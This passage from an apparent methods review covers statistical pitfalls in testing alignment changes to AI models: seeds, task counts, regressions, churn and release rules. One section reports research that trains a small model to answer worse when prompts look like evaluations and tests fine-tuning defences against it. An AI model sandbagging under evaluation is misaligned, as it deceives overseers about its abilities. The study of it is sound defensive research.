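| David and Gervais | Stock model or less restricted derivative | 30 security and 20 ordinary coding tasks | Five seeds per task, no retraining |
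| Konrad and colleagues | Fine-tuning recipe | 48 questions, then 300 new ones | Up to three training seeds |

### A large effect on 64 tasks

Liu and colleagues built tasks in which the user's instruction leaves out much of what the finished work needs. In their running example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a feature that retries them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and the initial instruction covers at most two of them. An agent's score is the share of the five that it satisfies.

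Agents received this instruction with either a literal system prompt, which told them to treat the instruction as complete, or an evidence system prompt, which told them to work out from the project what else the task required. On the first attempt, eight leading models scored 15.7 to 34.1 points higher with the evidence prompt.

Two of the models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ran the whole evaluation three times. The standard deviation between repetitions was at most 4.3 points. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 44.7% with the evidence prompt and 27.8% with the literal one, and DeepSeek averaged 64.8% and 45.4%. If the runs are independent, these gaps of 16.9 and 19.4 points have standard errors of about 2.3 and 2.6 points. Three repetitions are plenty for effects of this size. The other six models ran only once, but chance could explain their gaps only if they were much noisier than these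 two.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is less reliable. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 4.3 points higher when it had to write a plan before starting work, but each score came from a single run. Even if planning had no effect, the difference between two single runs of this model would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points.

The repetitions reused the same 64 tasks, so they provide no evidence about other tasks. The sample size for a claim about other tasks is 64, the number of tasks, not 320, the number of separate requirements. A 15.7-point gap on 64 independent tasks would be significant unless its standard deviation across tasks exceeded 64 points. A spread that large would mean that, on many tasks, one prompt met nearly every requirement and the other met almost none. An unlucky draw of tasks is therefore probably not the main weakness.

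The way Liu and colleagues made the tasks matters more. AI agents removed requirements from fully specified problems, and human reviewers checked that an agent could infer each missing requirement from the project. Real instructions are sometimes complete, and real projects don't always contain the missing information. In either case, an agent with the evidence prompt might waste effort or make unwanted changes. The experiment can't measure these effects, because every agent that received complete instructions also had the evidence prompt.

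The overall average also combines software and research tasks, which are very different kinds of work. With complete instructions, the eight models met every requirement on 89.1% of software tasks but only 49.0% of research tasks. Incomplete instructions also lowered performance more on the research tasks. The results apply to these models on these tasks, and probably to other tasks from the same pipeline with a similar mix of software and research. They don't show how the evidence prompt would affect ordinary user requests.

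### Eight training runs of one recipe

Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The training data were 549 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. In most pairs, the preferred answer was long and detailed, and the other was a shortened version without figures and dates. An extra training term kept the probability of the preferred answers high. Yuan trained eight models from the same baseline, each with a different seed.

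Each model then attempted three tasks of 160 items each. In the extraction task, it had to find a company's ticker, a section name and a date in a passage. In the JSON task, it had to write a structured request to a software tool, and in the routing task, it had to assign a query to one of five categories. The models always output the most probable token, so the seeds affected only training.

Yuan fixed a margin of five points, or eight items, after a pilot with two seeds. A task counted as preserved only if the data could rule out a change larger than that. On the six seeds after the pilot, extraction changed by −0.21 points, JSON by −3.33 and routing by −32.50. Extraction passed the test and routing clearly failed. The dates on the plan come from Yuan's own files, and no independent timestamp confirms them.

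The JSON result depends on what counts as the sample. Across all eight seeds, JSON accuracy fell by 3.52 points. Treating the eight models as the sample gives a 90% interval from −4.56 to −2.47, which is inside the margin. Treating the 160 items as the sample gives an interval from −5.31 to −1.95, which extends just beyond it. Yuan required both intervals to lie inside the margin, so JSON failed the test.

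The seed-level interval is narrow because the eight models lost similar amounts, but the item-level interval is wider because they kept failing the same items. The models lost 45 answers that the baseline got right, on only 17 items, and five of those items accounted for 28 of the losses. A new set of 160 items might include more or fewer items like those five. If the 45 losses had fallen on 45 different items, the item-level interval would have run from about −4.2 to −2.8 and JSON would have passed.

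The recipe's average loss on these 160 items is therefore probably below five points, but the loss on new items could be larger. An interval that allowed for both new models and new items would be at least as wide as the item-level one.

Extra seeds can't correct a scoring error that affects all of them. Partway through training, the models often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Their average extraction accuracy was 61.6% when scoring required an exact match and 98.8% when it accepted both forms.

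### What three of the eight seeds would have shown

Yuan published the result for every seed, so we can calculate what a three-seed experiment would have found. The table shows the results of the seed-level test for each of the 56 ways to choose three seeds from eight, using the same five-point margin. A change counts as significant if its 95% t interval excludes zero.

| Task | Range of average changes | Shown to be within five points | Significant change |
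|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −3.1 to +1.5 points | 31 of 56 | 1 of 56 |
| JSON | −5.2 to −2.1 points | 13 of 56 | 28 of 56 |
| Routing | −37.5 to −22.9 points | 0 of 56 | 50 of 56 |

Extraction and JSON both pass the seed-level test with eight seeds, but with three, extraction passes only a little more than half the time and JSON less than a quarter. Using three seeds doesn't make the estimates worse on average, but it makes the intervals much wider. A 90% interval extends 1.69 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three seeds and 0.67 with eight.

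For JSON, all 13 subsets that show the change is within the margin also show a significant loss. Both can be true because a real loss can be smaller than five points. Another 15 subsets show a significant loss but don't rule out one larger than five points. The remaining 28 do neither, and a developer with one of those subsets might report "no significant loss" even though all eight models lost accuracy.

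In six subsets, the 95% interval for the average routing loss includes zero. All six contain seeds 1 and 5, which had the smallest and largest losses, 16.9 and 45.0 points. The average losses in these subsets are between 28.8 and 32.5 points, but the losses vary too much between seeds to rule out an average of zero. A developer would still see that each of the three models had become much worse at routing. The uncertainty is about the recipe's average effect over many training runs.

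Using only the six seeds that followed the pilot, there are 20 possible subsets of three. Extraction passes in ten and JSON in seven, while routing shows a significant loss in all 20. Because the subsets share seeds, these counts describe this experiment and aren't general probabilities. They also leave out the item-level test, which needs the result for every item.

The experiment gives strong evidence that this recipe harms routing in this model and leaves extraction nearly unchanged, but it doesn't establish why. The preference data contained neither routing nor extraction examples, so a lack of examples doesn't by itself explain the difference. Yuan suggests that training on long answers may interfere with very short ones, but three tasks are too few to test that explanation. The results also come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of synthetic preference data.

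### A few tasks behind many successes

David and Gervais designed 30 security tasks in which an agent analyses small programs with deliberate flaws, inside a closed test environment. There are five types of task, such as locating a flaw or writing a report on one, with six tasks of each type. A program checks every result. The researchers compared four stock models with less restricted derivatives made by third parties. Both versions of each model attempted every task under five seeds, giving 150 pairs of runs per model, matched by task and seed.

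The derivative of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 21 of 150 runs (14.0%), compared with one (0.7%) for the stock model. McNemar's exact test on the matched runs gives a p-value of 0.000011. David and Gervais also ran a task-blocked test (the sign-flip test on task averages), which gives a p-value of 0.024, about 2,000 times as large but still significant. The second p-value is the right one for a claim about similar tasks.

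For the smaller Gemma 4 26B, the derivative succeeded in 16 runs and the stock model in none. The p-values are 0.00003 for the matched runs and 0.032 for the task-blocked test. The second p-value implies that all 16 successes came from six of the 30 tasks. Because the stock model never succeeded, every task with a difference favoured the derivative, and k such tasks give a task-blocked p-value of 2/2^k, which is close to 0.032 only when k = 6.

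The researchers added eight standard coding tasks as a control, and these provide a more extreme case. The Gemma 31B derivative succeeded in 15 of 40 runs and the stock model in none. Treating the runs as independent would give a p-value of 0.00006. The task-blocked p-value is 0.25, or 2/2³, so only three tasks showed a difference. With five seeds per task, the derivative must have solved those three tasks every time and the other five never. Although the results were the same across all five seeds, three tasks are weak evidence about coding tasks in general.

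### When the versions also differ in general ability

Pairing controls for task difficulty, but not for every difference between the versions. A less restricted derivative may also be better or worse than the stock model at writing code or using tools, so its score on security tasks could differ for reasons unrelated to the restrictions.

David and Gervais tested for this with 12 everyday coding tasks and the eight standard ones, none of them about security. The table gives the stock model's success rate, then the derivative's.

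| Model | Security tasks | Everyday coding | Standard coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0.0% → 40.0% | 0.0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.0% → 51.7% | 0.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 1.7% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Both Gemma derivatives gained more on ordinary coding than on security. The stock models solved none of the ordinary bugs, though they should have done better on these than on the security tasks if safety training was the reason they did badly on security. The records of the 31B runs also contain no refusals. The stock 31B model usually read the right file, but its final report named the relevant part of the code in 41% of runs, compared with 81% for the derivative.

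The software that connected the two models to their tools affected each model differently. The first version accepted only exactly formatted commands. On a ten-task subset, all 50 of the stock 31B model's runs failed because of tool use, compared with one of the derivative's 50. The main experiment used a less strict version, which eliminated these failures for both models. On that subset, the stock model still solved nothing, while the derivative's successes rose from five to ten.

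The researchers had set four conditions for blaming a gap on safety alignment:

- The derivative succeeds more often in matched runs.
- The stock model refuses or avoids more actions, or leaves out more security-related steps.
- Its losses occur at steps that the security work requires.
- Ordinary coding tasks do not show a similar gap.

The Gemma models do not meet the last condition. The Qwen and Llama models do not meet the first, because their derivatives did worse than the stock models. The Llama derivative had particular trouble with the tools, which caused 124 of its 150 security runs to fail, compared with 35 for the stock model.

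A general claim about safety restrictions would rest on four pairs of models. The derivative did better in two pairs and the stock model in the other two, and both Gemma derivatives came from the same outside developer. David and Gervais therefore claim only that, in this test environment, the two Gemma derivatives did better than their stock versions on security and on ordinary coding, and that the experiment can't show that safety training caused the difference.

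In Yuan's experiment, routing accuracy had fallen by 8.6 points after only 20 of the 180 steps of preference training. Some of this drop may have come from the abrupt start of training rather than the preferences. A control model trained for the same number of steps on neutral data would help separate the two explanations.

Using some tasks as controls makes effects harder to detect in a small experiment. Suppose a developer divides 48 tasks into 24 that the alignment change should affect and 24 that it shouldn't. If results vary equally in both groups, the difference between the average effects on the two groups has twice the standard error of the average effect on all 48 tasks. Detecting a selective effect would therefore take about four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size. But a few control tasks can still reveal gaps as large as those in the Gemma experiment,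 where the stock model failed everything.

### Forty-eight questions, then 300 new ones

Konrad and colleagues studied models that behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, to answer the same question less accurately in an evaluation than in ordinary use. The difference in accuracy is the installed gap. They then tested whether changes to the fine-tuning recipe would leave a smaller gap.

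A recipe must pass four checks before it counts as a safe fine-tuning defence:

1. **Reliability.** The model answers 48 questions, each in 20 wordings. The 95% interval for the change in the gap, calculated by resampling whole questions, must lie below zero.
2. **New subjects.** On 300 questions from subjects that were not in the training data, the gap must shrink by more than two standard errors. The standard error comes from two different formulas, and the result must pass with both.
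3. **Mechanism.** The change in the model's weights must match the claimed explanation. The check compares how far the weights moved along a direction linked to the unwanted behaviour with how far they moved along one linked to the task itself. A ratio below 0.6 counts as a targeted change, and a higher ratio as a general shrinking of the training update.
4. **Transfer.** The same recipe must reduce an installed gap in a second kind of behaviour by a similar amount.

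The recipe that came closest, AC-AdamW, limits how much training changes certain neurons. The researchers ran it with three training seeds, so its first check was close to a 48-by-3 experiment. All three seeds passed that check, and seed 42 reduced the gap by 15.6 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 27.3. On the 300 new questions, all three failed, with reductions of only 5.2, 5.4 and 4.7 points. The passing threshold for seed 42 was about 7.4 points.

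Konrad and colleagues may be right to conclude that the recipe closes the gap on familiar topics without changing the underlying behaviour, but chance could also explain much of the drop. The later estimate of 5.2 points lies inside the earlier interval, and the two estimates for seed 42 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. AC-AdamW also stood out from the other recipes partly because of its result on the 48 questions, so selection may have exaggerated that result.

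The smaller gap also came with a loss of general ability. The gap is accuracy in ordinary use minus accuracy under evaluation, so a recipe can reduce it by making the model worse in ordinary use. With seed 42, ordinary accuracy fell from 52.9% to 41.0%. That fall accounts for 11.9 of the 15.6 points by which the gap shrank, and higher accuracy under evaluation accounts for only 3.7. The standard requires researchers to report such a loss, but a recipe that causes one could still pass all four checks.

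### Whether the standard is too strict

The researchers applied the standard to 46 cells, each a combination of a recipe, model, task and seed. None passed all four checks, but only one has results for all four. Six are baselines with no defence to assess, and only 14 or 15 have results for the reliability check (the paper gives both numbers).

SafeLoRA is a published method for limiting the safety damage that fine-tuning can do. Konrad and colleagues tested it with one training seed. It reduced the gap by 5.0 points on the reliability check, with an interval that included zero, and by 2.7 points on the new questions, short of the 4.1 it needed. On the mechanism check, its ratio of 0.89 indicates general shrinking. The researchers had classified SafeLoRA as a targeted method, though its developers don't use that label. It would have passed if they had classified it as a shrinking method.

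SafeLoRA failed the transfer check because it worked much better on the second behaviour, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), than on the first. It reduced the installed gap for sycophancy by 30.0 points, which is 27.3 points more than its reduction for the first behaviour. The rule requires the two reductions to be within about 6.5 points of each other. That makes sense for a claim that a method has the same effect everywhere, but it is a strange reason to reject a claim that the method helps elsewhere. Konrad and colleagues describe the overall result as a narrow audit on one model family, not a judgement on SafeLoRA in general.

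They respond to the objection that their rules are too strict by arguing that a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that a recipe that passes only some of the checks is still worth reporting. They also show that their software gives a full pass to a made-up set of successful results. This proves that the rules don't contradict one another, but not that a good recipe would be likely to pass.

With so little data, many good recipes would fail the checks. At AC-AdamW's standard error of 3.7 points, a recipe with a true reduction of five points would pass the new-subjects check only about a quarter of the time. It would need a true reduction of about 10.5 points to pass 80% of the time. A recipe with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks would pass all four only 41% of the time.

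The full standard is therefore too strict for deciding which ideas to pursue, because it would discard many that work. It is better suited to deciding whether to announce a defence, if the claim includes a mechanism and transfer to other behaviour. A developer who claims only that a recipe reduces one gap doesn't need the third or fourth check, but still needs to test the recipe on new questions and measure lost ability.

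The three checks take little time at this scale. Once the answers to the 48 questions are available, the reliability check takes seconds, and the 300 new questions take about 90 seconds on one graphics processor. The transfer check requires another round of fine-tuning, which takes about half an hour for this small model and would take much longer for a large one. An exploratory study could run the first two checks on every candidate and the transfer check only on those a developer intends to recommend.

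## Reporting regressions

The average score reflects only the net change, which is gains minus regressions, so it stays the same whether a change gains six tasks and loses six or affects nothing. A developer also needs the gross change, which is gains plus regressions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) calls this churn. In the constructed example, the net change is 12 runs and the gross change is 26.

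Mitra and Mahmud's experiment included a test of almost the same size, with 49 questions about whether a piece of courtroom evidence is hearsay. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, and each model answered the questions with its old prompt and its new one. With the new prompt, GPT-4o-mini gained eight correct answers and lost nine, while GPT-4.1 Mini gained seven and lost six. Each model's total changed by one, although 17 outcomes changed for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

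Replacing a model with a newer one can have the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older model judged correctly.

### Summaries that hide more losses

Developers often reduce three runs of a task to a single result, for example by taking a majority vote or by counting the task as passed if any run passes. Suppose an alignment change lowers a task's true pass rate from 95% to 80%. The table gives the chance that the task is counted as passed before and after the change, under four ways of combining three runs.

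| Summary of three runs | Baseline | Changed version | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.7 |
| At least one pass | 99.99% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| Three passes | 85.7% | 51.2% | 34.5 |

The best-of-three score almost completely hides the loss. It suits systems that can check their answers and try again, but a user who gets only one answer needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds.

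The gap between these measures is large. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when an agent had to pass a task in all three runs instead of at least one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of them at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average score but second by the share of tasks it passed every time.

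Under a majority vote, a task that falls from three passes to two still counts as passed, but one that falls from two to one counts as failed. In the constructed example, the number of tasks passed by majority vote rises from 37 for the baseline to 41 for the changed version. The best-of-three score rises from 38 to 42, and the number of tasks with three passes rises from 36 to 40. All three summaries show a gain of four tasks, and none shows that the changed version fails two tasks on all three seeds that the baseline passed on all three.

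Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used two paired tests. McNemar's test compared the number of tasks that started passing every run with the number that stopped. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks differences by size, compared the number of passes on each task. When they gave Kimi 2.5 clearer instructions, the number of tasks it passed in all three runs rose by a net nine, which was not a significant change. The average number of passes per task rose significantly, by 0.14.

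Leaving out failed runs can also make a change look better than it is. In the constructed example, suppose nine of the changed version's 21 failures were crashes and the developer dropped them. Its score would rise from 85.4% to 123 out of 135, or 91.1%, and the apparent improvement would grow from 8.3 points to 14.0. Some crashes come from the test equipment, but others happen because the changed version takes too long or writes commands the software can't read. Dropping those would remove the effect the developer wants to measure.

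In *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control agent attempted 400 simulated episodes and succeeded in 56. Three others lacked complete records because the simulator session had expired. *ETA* reports 56 out of 400 as the main result, because the researchers had fixed the 400 episodes in advance, and gives 56 out of 397 separately. The two rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the same rule would have kept 30 lost episodes from inflating the main result.

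Category averages show where a change helped, but they can hide losses within a category and are unstable when a category has few tasks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models by asking each one 900 questions 50 times. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on 500 knowledge questions rose by 2.3 points, while the average on the 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points. Military science fell by 27.5 points, but it had only four questions, so a single question going from always right to always wrong would lower its average by 25 points.

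### A table for the 48 tasks

Reporting the number of passes for every task avoids most of these problems. The next table does this for the constructed example, with invented categories and severity ratings. It groups tasks with the same results to save space, but a published version would give each task its own row.

| Task | Category | Baseline passes | Changed version passes | Severity of a failure | Missing runs |
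|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | File handling | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Serious | 0 |
| 31 | File handling | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Minor | 0 |
| 19 | Code repair | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Minor | 0 |
| 40 | Code repair | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Minor | 0 |
| 3, 12 | File handling | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Minor | 0 |
| 15, 22, 28, 44 | Code repair | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Minor | 0 |
| 34 others | Both | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 serious, 29 minor | 0 |
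| 4 others | Both | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Minor | 0 |

If 16 tasks involved file handling and 32 involved code repair, the category averages would show no change in file handling and a 12.5-point rise in code repair. A reader could not tell from those averages that the changed version now fails task 7, which checks that the agent deletes only the files the user names.

The results paragraph could read as follows:

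> Each version attempted 48 tasks under three sampling seeds, with no missing runs. The changed version passed 123 of 144 runs (85.4%) and the baseline passed 111 (77.1%), a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% interval for new tasks of this kind: −3.6 to 20.2). The changed version passed 19 runs that the baseline failed, and failed 7 that the baseline passed. Six tasks rose from no passes to three, and two file-handling tasks, 7 and 31, fell from three passes to none. Two code-repair tasks had mixed results under both versions. Task 7 tests whether the agent deletes only the files that the user names, and a failure on it is classed as serious in the test plan. Three runs per version cannot confirm a regression on a single task, so the developers will run tasks 7 and 31 ten more times with each version before deciding on release.

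A further column could give the reason for each failure, such as a wrong answer, a refusal or an unreadable format. Xu and Wu found that the score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. Format errors would cause problems for a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but a person reading them might not notice.

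### When noise looks like a regression

A full table also lists regressions that are due only to chance. Suppose ten tasks have a true pass rate of 50% under both versions. In each pair of runs, the probability that the baseline passes and the changed version fails is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Ten tasks and three seeds make 30 pairs, so a change that did nothing would produce an average of 7.5 regressions and 7.5 gains.

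Looking at whole tasks is of limited help. On average, 3.4 of the ten tasks would have fewer passes under the changed version, and there is a 15% chance that at least one would fall from three passes to none.

The constructed example also has seven regressions, but six of them come from two tasks that passed every time before and failed every time afterwards. Its three seeds let the developer check for noise without further runs, by comparing each version with itself. Between two seeds, each version's results differ on an average of 1.3 of the 48 tasks. Under the same seed, the two versions differ on an average of 8.7 tasks. Most of the gross change therefore can't be random variation in the answers.

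Mitra and Mahmud made a similar check by running an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following questions, and one outcome changed. In a separate run with a different starting prompt, ten outcomes changed after GPT-5 edited the prompt. Both comparisons used temperature zero. Outcomes usually vary more between repeated runs with ordinary sampling, so a developer who uses it could see much more noise.

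### Testing a single task

Task 7 fell from three passes to none, but this is not decisive evidence of a regression. Fisher's exact test, which compares two pass rates, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. If the version made no difference, the three passes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. Two of the 20 ways to choose three runs put all the passes in one version, so the p-value is 2/20.

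With three runs per version, even a fall from three passes to none gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, so the design can't confirm a regression on any single task at the 0.05 threshold. With four runs per version, a fall from four passes to none would give 2/70, or 0.029. But testing all 48 tasks makes a false alarm more likely. A simple correction divides the threshold by 48, which gives about 0.001, and even a complete reversal then takes seven runs per version to fall below it.

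A developer can disclose an unconfirmed loss and rerun the task. The new test should use only the new runs, because the developer chose the task for its bad result in the old ones. If each version gets ten new runs and the baseline passes all ten, the changed version must fail at least five for the p-value to be below 0.05 (five failures give 0.033). A developer retesting several tasks needs a stricter threshold.

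The original score should stay in the report whatever the rerun finds. If developers rerun only the losses and replace failures with later passes, they will remove some of the bad luck from the changed version's score but none of the good luck. To revise the score fairly, they would have to rerun every task the same number of times.

### Counting reliable changes

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the term negative flip for a case that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applied the idea to language tasks and divided the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. In the constructed example, the negative flip rate is 7/144, or 4.9%. The changed version fails 21 runs, and the baseline passed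 7 of them, so the second measure is 7/21, or one third.

Both measures count unlucky answers along with real losses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate the two with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's improvement is larger than measurement error:

reliable change index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / standard error of the difference.

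A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Cacioli applied this to a minor Llama update and a larger Qwen update, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and ten answers per question from each model.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions at floor or ceiling under both versions | 52.4% | 67.4% |
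| Reliably improved, share of all questions | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated, share of all questions | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Reliably improved, share of the remaining questions | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably deteriorated, share of the remaining questions | 28.4% | 39.0% |

More than half of the questions were at the floor (never answered correctly) or the ceiling (always answered correctly) under both versions, so they couldn't show a change. Among the rest, the many gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

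The Llama figures need caution because they are inconsistent. The shares of all questions imply 426 reliable changes, but the shares of the remaining 952 questions imply 591. The Qwen figures are consistent, at 560 changes either way.

The index also uses one standard error for every question, although answers vary most when the pass rate is near 50%. It counts any difference of two or more passes out of ten as reliable, but a question with a true pass rate of 50% under both versions would show a difference that large about half the time. Cacioli reports that using separate standard errors for easy and hard questions classified even more changes as reliable. Still, noise is an unlikely explanation for most of the Qwen results, because half of the reliable changes were differences of nine or ten passes out of ten.

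Cacioli also compared the counts with those expected if the version labels were shuffled. For Qwen, chance could produce up to 299 deteriorated questions, more than the 254 observed. That maximum is about what one would expect if coin tosses decided the direction of each of the 560 changes. The check therefore appears to test whether losses were unusually common among the changes, not whether the questions changed at all, so the 254 losses could still be real.

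Xu and Wu used a stricter method, with 50 answers per question from each model. They counted a change as reliable only if the pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was significant on Fisher's test after correction for multiple testing. On 100 hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, with 17 problems reliably improved and six reliably worse. When they shuffled the individual answers between the two versions, they found no reliable changes. They chose benchmarks on which these models had mixed results, so the shares of changed problems would probably be smaller on easier tests.

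They also used their data to check how well a single run identifies regressions, drawing one answer per question from each model at random. Across nine comparisons, they counted 175 apparent regressions. Only 87, about half, were on questions that had reliably got worse, and eight were on questions that had reliably improved. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions, more than half.

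Developers have no general shortcut for finding these losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answers. The most useful sign differed between multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, and combining several signs rarely worked better than using the best one.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

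Conventional software tests return only pass or fail, even when three runs are too few to support either verdict. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to tests of AI agents. The developer sets a required pass rate for a task and calculates a 95% confidence interval from repeated runs. The task passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

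If the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% success rate over 200 runs gives an interval from about 85.1% to 93.4%, and the task passes. With three runs, the lower limit is 44% even if the agent passes all of them. An agent that never failed would need at least 22 runs for the task to pass.

A separate verdict covers regressions between two versions:

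- **Fail:** the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum that the developer chose in advance.
- **Pass:** the difference is not significant, and the test had enough power to detect a fall of that size.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result.

The two kinds of verdict differ on task 7. The changed version passed none of its three runs, which puts the upper limit on its pass rate at 56%, so it fails a requirement of 85%. But the regression verdict is inconclusive, because the one-sided test Bhardwaj uses gives a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the rule requires a value below 0.05. The developer has good evidence that the changed version is unreliable on this task, but too little evidence about how reliable the baseline was.

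Large falls are easier to confirm than small ones. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 215 runs per version to detect a fall from 90% to 80% on one task with 90% power. Few developers would do that many runs on all 48 tasks, so results for most small regressions will remain inconclusive.

In AgentAssay, one failed task fails the whole set. Without a correction, 48 independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false failure 91% of the time. Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/48, the next with 0.05/47, and so on. This controls false alarms, but it makes a real loss on a single task harder to confirm. A set also doesn't pass if any task is inconclusive. With three runs per task and a high required rate, every task that doesn't fail will be inconclusive.

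### Severity and rules for release

Pass counts treat all tasks as equally important. In the constructed example, the changed version repairs more code, but it also deletes files that the user didn't name. One way to compare these effects is to weight the tasks. If a minor task counts as 1 and a serious task as w, the changed version gains 6 points from its six new passes, loses 1 for task 31 and loses w for task 7. The two unstable tasks cancel out. The net score change is 5 − w, so the change looks beneficial if w is below 5 and harmful if w is above 5.

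A developer who chose the weights after seeing the results could get either answer, so the weights have to be in the test plan before the run. Even then, a weighted total can hide a loss because it is an average, so the report should also give the number of serious failures.

Some losses may be too serious to trade for any number of gains. Chen and colleagues treated safety regressions this way when their robot agent proposed changes to its own instructions. The system would adopt a proposal only if it passed a check of the safety rules and a separate review, reproduced the original success, and then improved results on new tasks without any safety regression. No proposal met all the conditions. With one set of instructions copied from successful attempts, the agent succeeded in one of 30 new episodes, compared with four of 30 without it.

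When results are noisy, a strict veto can block harmless changes. The constructed example has six serious tasks. If each had a true pass rate of 95% under both versions, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of their 18 pairs of runs showed a regression and triggered the veto.

But a p-value isn't always what matters. If the log shows that the agent deleted the wrong files, the developer knows that the changed version can do this, even if it is unclear whether the baseline does it less often. The failure needs attention in either case. A developer could deal with both problems by writing a rule like this before the run:

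1. Count missing runs as failures unless the log shows that the test equipment caused them, and list every exclusion.
2. If the changed version fails any run of a serious task, read the log and run that task 20 more times with each version.
3. Hold the release if the log shows harm that users could not undo, or if the changed version passes fewer than 19 of the 20 new runs.
4. Report losses on minor tasks, but release the change if the average result and the serious tasks meet their conditions.

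The numbers are only examples, and even 20 passes out of 20 would not rule out a rare failure. The rule must fix the number of reruns because a developer who can stop at any time may keep rerunning the test until the result looks acceptable. Bhardwaj also describes a sequential test, which lets the developer stop early when the evidence crosses a preset limit.

Reducing the gross change shouldn't become a goal in itself, since a change that does nothing would score best. In a small follow-up experiment, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 which answers its previous edit had gained and lost. The number of changed outcomes fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per round on the 25 questions used for feedback, but accuracy on the test questions fell by more than five points whether or not GPT-5 had this information.

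### Whether to publish every loss

Developers may worry that a full table will help critics more than readers. A critic could quote task 7, leave out the six tasks that improved, and claim that the new version is dangerous. A comparison on 48 tasks will nearly always show some loss, and part of it will be noise. A company that publishes its losses may look worse than a competitor that publishes only an average.

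This is a real drawback, but withholding the table lets the developer select examples in the same way. Readers would have to trust that the three examples in a press release, or the published average, are typical of the rest. With the full table, anyone can check whether a critic's example is typical. The developer can make that easier by printing the gains next to the losses and by including the comparison of each version with itself, which shows how many losses to expect from chance. The developer can also use a rule written before the run to explain why one loss stopped a release and another didn't.

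Developers have better reasons to withhold the tasks themselves. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, and some safety tests contain harmful material. But developers can publish the outcomes without the questions. Mitra and Mahmud say that any release of their records would contain only question numbers and outcomes, while Xu and Wu published every response so that others could check or rescore the results without querying the models again. For a private set of 48 tasks, a developer could publish each task's number, category, severity and pass counts, and let an outside reviewer read the tasks and logs.

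## When the baseline already passes almost everything

The baseline in the constructed example fails ten of the 48 tasks under seed 1, so an alignment change has room to improve the results. A stronger baseline may leave much less room. A ceiling effect occurs when scores gather at the top of a scale and the tasks can no longer measure an improvement.

If the baseline passes all 48 tasks, the changed version can only tie or do worse. If the baseline passes 46, the best possible result is two gains and no regressions, for which the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.50. The table gives the best case for other baselines, with one outcome per task.

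| Baseline passes | Most gains possible | Lowest p-value for an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | none |
| 47 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 46 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 44 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 43 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 42 | 6 | 0.031 |

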